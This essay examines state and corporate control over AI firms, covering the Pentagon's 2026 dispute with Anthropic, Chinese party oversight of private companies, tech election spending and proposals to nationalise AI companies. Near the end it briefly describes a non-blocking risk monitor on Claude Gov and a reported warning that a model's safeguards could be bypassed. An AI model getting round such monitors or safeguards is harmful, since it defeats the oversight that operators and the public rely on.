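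The trade associations supporting Anthropic describe a more immediate harm. They warn that if a dispute over contract terms can end in a ban, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. Their members use Claude to write code and test security, and some would need at least six months to replace it, so punishing one developer harms many other suppliers. The associations have an obvious interest in making this harm sound large. They are also only predicting that companies will leave, and many of their members would have to give up valuable contracts for that to happen.

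Communist Party authority evidently did not prevent China from making rapid progress in AI, though the country might have moved faster without it. Thierer (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up with the United States. Private dominance also has dangers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. It also criticizes AI companies for presenting any restraint on their power as a threat to national security.

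The argument about invention applies mainly to government ownership and direction of research. The Pentagon's contract clause is a much smaller intrusion, because a company could accept it and still choose its own research, investors and products. Anthropic's refusal therefore needs a different defence.

### Who checks the companies

The most common objection is that executives are unelected. Amodei agrees with much of it. He writes that AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and could use their products to "brainwash" millions of users. In a later 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that the East India Company, a business, took on some of the functions of a state. He worries that AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

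Defenders can reply that refusing to supply something takes much less authority than ordering someone to supply it. Newspaper editors and doctors are not elected, yet a democracy is safer when they can refuse an official's request. This reply is much weaker in the case that worries Michael, where a sole supplier's model stops working during an operation.

Companies also change their policies when restraint becomes expensive. For example, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles in 2025. Amodei describes the same pressure on safeguards against biological weapons. The filters that block dangerous answers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and a competitor could save that money by dropping its own. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by abandoning a precaution that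 all of them would be better off keeping.

Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is some evidence that it will accept losses for its principles. But Washington had no reason to object to that decision, so it shows little about how much the company would sacrifice to resist its own government. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* also criticizes Amodei for treating the commercial race as an outside force, when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

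Amodei's answer to commercial pressure is regulation that binds every developer. He now supports compulsory outside testing and a government power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. This would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. The power to block releases would also give officials a new way to punish a company that displeased them, so he wants it confined to those risks and protected against political favouritism. Companies would then need independent courts to enforce those limits.

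The remaining problem is that this check relies on one founder. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, but another chief executive might have accepted them. He has noticed that technology companies are reluctant to criticise the government. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and Amodei wants the industry to try stronger arrangements. A trust can make a company's policy less dependent on one person, but it has no authority over a rival that takes the contract instead.

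Laws would bind both the rival and the government. Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ending the purchase of bulk data for domestic surveillance, and possibly giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. If Congress adopted these limits, they would not depend on who ran Anthropic. A company's refusal could give legislators a reason to act and perhaps some time to do so, though the Pentagon's quick move to other suppliers suggests they may not have much.

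## The view that party leadership gives a state lasting control

A public refusal like Anthropic's is hard to imagine from a Chinese AI company. The Communist Party sets the country's long-term aims, private firms compete within them, and no founder can openly contest them. People who see this as a strength think it gives a state more lasting control than contracts or lawsuits can.

Segal counts the stability of this relationship among China's advantages in AI, though he doesn't recommend party rule. He contrasts it with the United States, where the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. A government that punishes a supplier during a war may hurt itself as much as the company, and China's leaders are much less likely to face that situation.

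### The case for the Chinese arrangement

The party's long hold on power lets companies plan. A Chinese founder can read the party's five-year plan and expect the same party to write the next one, whereas in the United States President Trump revoked President Biden's rules for AI developers within two years. For the 2026–2030 plan, the party's Central Committee listed embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, among its new drivers of growth. It also urged companies to explore diverse technical routes, according to the state outlet ECNS in *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026). The party sets the goals, and more than 6,000 AI companies compete over how to meet them.

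The party also rarely has to make threats, because Chinese founders have little reason to expect a court to overturn the party's decisions. Officials therefore avoid losing time and goodwill in an open fight.

Segal states his claim about stability in a sentence and doesn't test it. The party has stayed in charge, but its policy has been much less stable. It began a crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and was courting their founders by 2025. Nobody doubted its authority in either period, which may be enough for a government that wants control. An investor deciding whether to fund ten years of research would probably care more about the change in policy.

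### Party leadership over private firms

The party's General Office set out the doctrine in September 2020 in *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy*, available in English from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. United front work is the party's effort to win over and organise influential people outside its ranks. The General Office calls private business people "our people" and wants them to "unswervingly listen to and follow the Party".

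Officials have two jobs under this doctrine. Their political job is to keep a database of leading entrepreneurs, recruit suitable ones into the party, and vet those who might sit in legislatures and advisory bodies. They should also supervise the forums and salons that business clubs hold, and train the next generation of owners to follow the party as their elders did. Their other job is to assist companies by consulting them before making policy, passing on their complaints, and helping them recover unpaid debts and wrongly seized property.

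The General Office wants companies to join national strategies, strengthen the party organisations inside them and explore a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics". It also wants a core of entrepreneurs who are "reliable and useful at critical moments". CSIS's *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector* interprets this as a call for more ideological work and influence in private business. Most of the methods are persuasion, honours and access to officials, so a founder who keeps his distance from the party loses the honours and access well before anyone has to punish him.

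### The new-type national system

The "new-type national system", also translated as the "whole-of-nation" approach, is the party's method for core technologies that China cannot reliably buy abroad. In Webster and Loke's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Loke describes it as a balance between strong government organisation and resources and an acknowledged role for the market.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, applied this view to AI in April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. The session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi wanted better domestic chips and software, and Business Recorder reports that he promised help through government procurement, intellectual property rights, research and training.

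Officials therefore have to supply what companies lack and buy some of what they make. Companies are supposed to work on the technologies the party considers most urgent, even where other products would sell better. Xi has also told officials to let capable private firms lead national research projects and use major state research facilities, so companies that take part can benefit considerably.

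### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology and resources between civilian firms and the armed forces. Segal describes a comprehensive plan, developed over the last decade, to speed technologies with both civilian and military uses to the People's Liberation Army. The plan calls for officials to connect companies with the army and for companies to look for military uses for their existing products.

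In 2018, for example, China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, offered awards for the best AI applications that could serve both civilian and military users, The Diplomat reported in 2021. The corporation was the highest-ranking member of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-sponsored group that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had joined. State-backed members held fewer seats than private ones but nearly dominated the alliance's leadership.

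If the policy works, every civilian advance adds to what the army can use. But companies can choose not to enter a contest. Only the military's purchasing records can show how much it receives.

### How guidance funds work

Money gives companies a more ordinary reason to follow the party's aims. Guidance funds mix public and private money and are supposed to earn a return as well as serve industrial policy, as Luong, Arnold and Murphy explain in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021). Officials had set up 1,741 of them by early 2020. A typical fund works roughly as follows:

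1. A national or local government chooses the industries it wants to develop and sets a target size for the fund.
2. It contributes 20 to 30 percent of the target, according to The Diplomat, and looks for private investors to provide the rest. It sometimes attracts them by forgoing interest or covering their losses.
3. The fund buys shares in companies in the chosen industries.
4. Other private investors may take the state's money as a sign of official support and invest in the same companies.

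Suppose a government puts 250 million yuan into a hypothetical fund of 1 billion, and the fund loses 200 million. If all investors share the loss in proportion to their stakes, the government loses 50 million and the private investors lose 150 million. If the government has promised to cover private losses, it loses the whole 200 million. The promise makes it easier to raise money, but gives private investors much less reason to check whether the fund's companies are any good.

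Some evidence suggests that private money follows government money. Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in Artificial Intelligence*, compared government and private venture capital funds across China. The government funds spread their money over more places and chose companies with weaker records, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Among AI firms with both kinds of investor, 71 percent had received government money first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the research.

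That figure leaves out companies that took state money and never attracted a private investor, so we can't use it to estimate how often the signal fails. Faster growth is also easier from a low starting point. The Stanford summary leaves open whether the gains in innovation justified the cost.

The state's share of China's venture capital market has grown. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, find that government venture capital has expanded rapidly since 2014 and that its growth gradually overtook that of private funds. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, a partner at the investment firm Lighthouse Capital says that state-backed investors supplied 41 percent of the money in yuan funds in 2023, up from 20 percent in 2014. This increase suggests that a little public money does not reliably attract a lot of private money, though private investors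 may have had other reasons to withdraw.

The Diplomat lists weaknesses in China's government guidance funds, including duplicated funds, poor management, investments with no strategic value and trouble raising or spending money. Officials' involvement in daily decisions also attracted corruption and led to bad investments. Caixin Global's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over* (2025) reports growing complaints from investors that the funds dominate and distort the market, although many investors expect the funds to stay. CSET's *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* also describes many of the funds as badly designed and inefficient, but finds that they have many advantages over China's older industrial policies.

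State-backed funds' returns may matter less for control than their position as shareholders. A founder who depends on these funds for the next funding round has good reason to stay close to official priorities, even if the funds are badly run.

### The February 2025 meeting

Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing on February 17, 2025. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, counts 31 guests. Six of them spoke:

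- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei
- Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of New Hope, an agricultural company
- Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, also attended, as did Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma of Alibaba. RIETI found no property developers among the guests.

The choice of guests suggested that the party wanted private companies to lead in chips, AI and robotics. Jack Ma had been out of public view since November 2020, when the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group was called off. RIETI describes his return as a sign that the government was moving from strict regulation to support, but his return was also a reminder that the party decides who is in favour.

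Xi told the entrepreneurs that the party's basic policies on private business "cannot and will not be changed", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). The party published most of his speech six months later, and Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) translates it. He promised fairer access to markets, payment of overdue government bills and fewer arbitrary fines and inspections. In return, he wanted entrepreneurs to be grateful for the party's policies, "remember the source of wealth" and step forward when the country needed them.

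Xi had practical reasons to be friendly to founders, since the party can remove any one of them but needs them as a group. By Xi's own figures, private firms account for more than 92 percent of Chinese enterprises, over 80 percent of urban jobs and more than half of tax revenue.

### The party's latest demands

Supervision has not eased despite the friendlier tone. In a resolution published on November 1, 2026, the Central Committee called for stronger party work in internet platforms and "technology-innovation" companies, a category that presumably includes AI developers. It also called for a system to transfer supervision of internet companies' party organisations to higher-level authorities, the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *中共拟建立互联网企业党组织提级管理机制*. The city of Beijing had already done this with seven large companies, including JD.com and Meituan.

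Huang Jianfa, a senior party personnel official, said the aim was to increase the party's appeal, cohesion and influence in emerging fields, according to Xinhua's *CPC to promote Party building in emerging sectors* (2026). The party would have less reason to keep extending its organisation into these companies if it were sure of its influence over them.

### Whether the loyalty is real

According to its 2020 opinion, the General Office wants entrepreneurs to identify with the party politically, ideologically and emotionally, but officials can only observe what people say and do. A founder who disagrees with the party has good reason to make the same speeches as one who believes in it.

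The AI industry alliance offers some evidence that companies can join a state organisation without following the state's priorities. In December 2017 the government set targets for products such as service robots and video identification systems. The Diplomat found that many of the alliance's AI companies specialised instead in business software, which had better market prospects.

The party isn't satisfied with its own members either. *China Communist Party tightens discipline and loyalty* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that, after more than a decade of anti-corruption campaigns, party leaders admitted in the November resolution that they had not fundamentally solved the problem of "ideological impurity". The resolution was about party members rather than company founders, but the party has more power over its members and still finds their loyalty hard to judge.

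Supporters of the arrangement can reply that obedience is enough. If officials order a company to withhold a model, they can see whether it complies, whatever its founder privately thinks. This reply is much weaker when the state needs the company to work hard. An AI company could accept a military project, assign it to its weaker researchers and blame the poor results on a shortage of chips, and officials would struggle to prove otherwise.

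### Whether the centre knows what to ask for

Central planners can direct an industry well only if they choose sensible goals. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's success strengthened Beijing's belief in progress through better software. So the party's leaders were learning from a private company at least as much as they were guiding it. Their willingness to learn is to their credit, but it also suggests that the next important idea may come from a company doing work they have not asked for.

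The party's goals can also conflict. Xi endorsed open-source AI in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance*. Later that year, his government proposed export controls on some of the most advanced models, with easier treatment for open-source ones, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A loyal company could reasonably be unsure which goal would take priority when it released its next model.

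### Whether local officials carry it out

Xi himself has doubts about this. He told the entrepreneurs in February 2025 that some regions had not fully carried out measures to support private business, and that some officials still misunderstood how they should deal with companies. He insisted that officials execute the Central Committee's decisions with "no ambiguity, no delay, no discount", which suggests that some were not doing so.

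Officials can also be too enthusiastic, because a local leader who wants promotion has good reason to build whatever the centre praises, even if the neighbouring province is building the same thing. TechRadar describes idle computing power in national data centres after earlier overspending, and Xi has warned provinces against repeating that overspending. In October 2026 the party and cabinet told officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and said they would hold accountable those responsible for major losses, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026).

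Those instructions may discourage waste, but they also make it dangerous for an official to back an unproven company. Most young technology companies fail, and an official who expects to be blamed for the losses will probably prefer a large, well-connected firm to a startup that could become the next DeepSeek.

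## The view that technology companies have outgrown the state

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, questions whether governments could command AI companies. People who argue over whether governments should do so usually assume that they could. Since 2021 Bremmer has argued that the world is becoming "technopolar", meaning that a few large technology companies hold the kind of power that used to belong to states. In 2025 he added that the people who own these companies have begun to capture the government meant to oversee them.

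### Companies as sovereigns

States have dominated world politics since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which tied sovereignty to territory. Bremmer's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* argues that a handful of companies can now take control of societies, economies and even national security from states. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes his claim that these companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, beyond the reach of regulators. The owner of a large platform decides who may speak there, what they may sell and how to punish those who break the rules.

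*Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, by Bremmer, gives an example from the war in Ukraine. In early 2022 Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Months later Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. He refused because he feared escalation, and by Bremmer's account even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

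Starlink is good evidence that a company can overrule a government that has no other supplier. But Ukraine was a foreign customer. SpaceX launches its rockets under American licences and sells a lot to American agencies, so the US government had ways to press Musk that Ukraine lacked, whether or not it seriously tried them.

Comparisons of size are less convincing. Daily Maverick puts the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion, about the same as India's GDP. But GDP is what a country produces in a year, while a company's value is what investors would pay today for all its future profits. Corporate power can also fade quickly. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) says that in the 2010s many serious people regarded Facebook as a public utility whose dominance would last unless Washington intervened, but teenagers then lost interest in it.

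Bremmer also wrote in 2025 that no government could move fast enough to rein in AI companies. The export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly put on two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggest otherwise. Yet officials seem to have relied on another technology company for information about one of the models. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned them that users might be able to bypass that model's safeguards.

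Bremmer has changed his account. He now describes a hybrid world in which governments have won back some control through export bans and industrial policy. This has hurt global companies such as Apple, while Microsoft and Palantir have profited from their closeness to Washington. He thinks some Silicon Valley leaders, after years of trying to escape the state, have responded by trying to capture it. One reason he gives is that AI and other frontier technologies cannot grow without state support. But that dependence also gives the state leverage over the companies, so it could be evidence either for or against the view that they have outgrown the state.

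### What the election money bought

The 2026 US congressional elections are a useful test of the second claim because technology companies and investors spent heavily on them. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

The AI industry has two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic. The table combines figures from The Straits Times' *US midterms* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

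| Spender | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | Lost his largest bet, $205 million on the Texas Senate race |
| Fairshake (cryptocurrency companies) | $166 million | Failed to stop Sherrod Brown in Ohio, at a cost of $64 million |
| Public First | Over $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, by an early count |

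The two AI networks therefore spent at least $117 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a lower total of $79 million from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Part of the gap may be because the tracker covers only House and Senate seats, while Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

Personal donations were even larger. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Some of this money paid for Leading the Future, so we can't add it to the totals in the table. Meta announced another $65 million for state politics (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

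Anthropic's role is harder to measure. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says the company supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave on the condition that its donations not be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees its other money for campaigns.

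Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't mean its money was more persuasive. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Their largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan points out. Leading the Future also lost a planned second donation of $25 million from Brockman, who dropped it because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly, according to NDTV Profit.

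In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won on the same night that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Exit polls found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Republicans were losing nationwide for other reasons, including the cost of living and the war in Iran, so we should be careful about blaming any one defeat on AI money.

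Money seems to work better in small races and when the aim is to block something. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). In California, billionaires and other opponents of a one-time 5 percent wealth tax outspent its supporters 250 to 1 and appeared to have beaten it.

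Blocking a bill in Congress is also easier than passing one, because a bill must pass both houses and survive a possible veto. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future reminded its opponents that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network may therefore get much of what it wants if Congress does nothing about AI, but it also wants federal rules that override state laws, and it needs a majority to pass those.

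### Access and its limits

People from the industry have also served in government. Musk received sweeping authority over the federal bureaucracy in early 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as Trump's AI czar, and Emil Michael came to the Pentagon from Silicon Valley. Andreessen joined a Pentagon policy board in June 2026, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

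The administration then pursued some policies that the industry had asked for. Trump revoked Biden's rules for AI developers, which many technology investors had attacked. In February 2026 Leading the Future was planning to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favoured a single national approach to AI. In March the White House proposed a framework that would override state AI laws, and Leading the Future's nonprofit arm urged Congress to adopt it, Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker* reports. The donations may not have caused these policies, since the administration already included people who shared the donors' opinions.

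Musk's experience suggests that access is easy to lose. He had spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump in 2024. Bremmer described Musk's power over the government in May 2025, and Musk lost it within weeks. He left his post at the end of that month and attacked Trump's tax and spending bill. Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts, and Tesla's shares fell 14 percent in a day. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat, and Congress passed the bill despite his opposition.

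Neither man had a good alternative to cooperating, because NASA and SpaceX would each have struggled to replace the other. By 2026 Musk was again funding Republican campaigns.

Sacks has had less dramatic trouble. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he opposes government stakes in AI companies and warned against nationalization while Trump, his former boss, was considering such stakes. OpenAI's president gives generously to Republicans, but the administration still dictated which customers could have the company's new models.

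Nvidia has done better. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider some sales of AI chips to China case by case, but wanted a share of the proceeds. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November over alleged misconduct, then reinstated him within two weeks, reportedly under heavy lobbying from the White House. Huang's access to Trump may have saved his job, but it has also made him less independent, since a chief executive who owes his position to the president will find it harder to refuse him.

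The technology elite clearly influences the American government, but "capture" is too strong a word. Its members want different things. OpenAI's president and Anthropic, for example, funded opposite sides in the same elections. The elite is also most influential when the US president already agrees with it.

### Public ownership as a remedy

Some people who worry about the power of technology companies want the public to own part or all of these companies. The idea has unusually broad support. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir's Alex Karp had been warning other executives about nationalization for six months. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" of superintelligence.

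The proposals and deals differ a lot in how much control they would give the state:

| Proposal or deal | Size | Voting rights | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of large AI companies | Voting shares, for blocking decisions | Introduced in June 2026, not passed |
| OpenAI's offer | Up to 5% | No terms reported | No deal announced |
| US stake in Intel | 9.9% | Votes mostly pledged to the board's side, no board seat | Agreed in August 2025 |
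| Indian stake in Sarvam AI | "Small", with no figure reported | No terms reported | Reported as a possibility |
| Ackerman's call | Whole companies | Full control | A published argument, not a bill |

**Sanders's tax.** Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own half of those companies. His bill would put a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock, paid in shares instead of cash. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. A company with 100 million shares that paid with new ones would have to issue another 100 million to give the public half. The existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

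A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state, would hold the shares. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. An annual dividend of 5 percent on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

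Sanders's office also claims that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is only partly true. The fund would have paid nothing for its shares, but those shares would lose value like everyone else's, and the dividend would probably shrink.

Sanders took the idea from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* (2026), they leave the rate to politicians but say it should give the public an adequate voice in corporate decisions while discouraging as little private investment as possible. A 50 percent rate surely serves the first aim better than the second. The Free Beacon called the plan political posturing while Democrats were in the minority. They have since won the House, but Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill in the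 new Congress in January, and Trump could veto it.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI, after more than a year of talks, proposed donating a stake of between 1 and 5 percent. A 5 percent stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Trump told TIME around the start of October that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed a stake, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

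Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that the 5 percent stakes Sam Altman wants from six companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose 10 percent annually, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade and have no shares left. Hill and Menke instead want a permanent fund that, like Norway's, pays out only its returns.

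The US government paid for its $8.9 billion stake in Intel largely with money it had already promised the company. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making secure chips, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Trump has since said it is "probably not too late" to buy a stake in Nvidia, though he has announced no plan to do so.

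Kalash thinks India's possible stake in Sarvam AI matters mainly as a precedent, because other governments that subsidise AI companies could also ask for shares.

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) goes furthest, calling for full nationalization. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wrote on October 30 that oligarchs should not control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permitting a model to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms legal. But he is right that the company is helping to write the rules for its own industry.

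Many readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to nationalize the companies. He calls nationalization "a sovereignty question", which is close to Bremmer's view of the problem. But the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so a court would probably make the government pay the owners.

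Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would nationalize the two companies only after investors had lost faith in them. The price would then be lower, but the public might be buying a failed business.

### Money without control

Companies can separate ownership from control by giving some shares more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 20, with ten votes each, and the other 80 have one vote each, which makes 280 votes. A government that held 50 of the one-vote shares would receive half of any dividend but cast only 18 percent of the votes. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have founders' shares with extra votes.

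Even with exactly half the votes, a government could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one. Shareholders vote mainly on directors, mergers and other major questions. They don't decide what a model learns or which customers receive it. A state that wants a say in these decisions would need board seats, special veto rights or a law.

Senator Sanders's bill tries to give the government real control of AI companies through voting shares, and his critics consider this the worst part of the bill. *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (Reason, 2026) objects to the government's power to block corporate decisions, and the magazine later argued that using humanity's knowledge does not mean that a company owes humanity anything. Bremmer's fears raise another problem. If technology billionaires have already captured the government, giving it half of every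 AI company would not take power away from them unless the commissioners were more independent than the president who nominated them.

### Shareholder, customer and regulator

A government that owned part of OpenAI would also buy its products and regulate them. If delaying a dangerous model would cut the company's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent public stake would lose about $4.3 billion at the March valuation, so officials would have a financial reason to allow the model's release. The Pentagon would have a similar reason to choose OpenAI over a rival in which the government had no shares. If the government owned Nvidia stock, its export controls would affect the value of its own shares.

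Kalash thinks limited public ownership can work if governments keep these roles apart. No ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI should run the separate fund he proposes, with its capped or suspended votes, and any board members should be independent and have a narrow financial mandate. His other main safeguards are:

- The government gets no special power over what models say, and the company gets no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law.
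- Agencies buy AI through open tenders and keep records that auditors can check.
- The state promises no rescue if the company fails, but negotiates protections such as continued service for essential public users.

Critics doubt that this would be enough. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that AI companies are willing to give up stock because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they lose. Techdirt sees the same bargain as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

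Suspending the fund's votes would not solve this, because a government with non-voting shares still gains when the company's value rises. Kalash's other rules would help, but the politicians who made them could relax them if a company in the fund got into trouble. Even if the safeguards worked, the public would receive money from AI companies without gaining much power over them. That may be a good way to share the profits, but it does little to address Bremmer's complaint.

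Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax the companies' energy use and fund public AI, models that the government develops. A good public model would give the government an alternative to relying on the companies, which a small shareholding does not. It would also be very expensive, and a frontier model would be hard to fund from current federal research budgets.

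## Whether a government can compel a company that refuses

In February 2026 the US government told Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude or face punishment. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out most of its threats within a week. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government was allowed to do so. Court documents are a better guide to the dispute than either side's public statements, because government lawyers had to name the powers officials were using and give up claims they could not support.

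### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

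Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth extended that demand to every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

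These restrictions were contractual, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If Anthropic had somehow learned that an officer was using Claude Gov for prohibited surveillance, it could only have complained about a breach of contract.

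Anthropic's training might still have led Claude to refuse the officer's request. That possibility mattered little in California but a great deal in the appeals court in Washington.

### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

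Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. They are not completely incompatible, since an army that depends on a supplier it distrusts has reason both to secure the product and to look for a replacement. But the designation required a finding about sabotage, and it is hard to see why officials who feared sabotage by a company would want to force it to keep supplying them.

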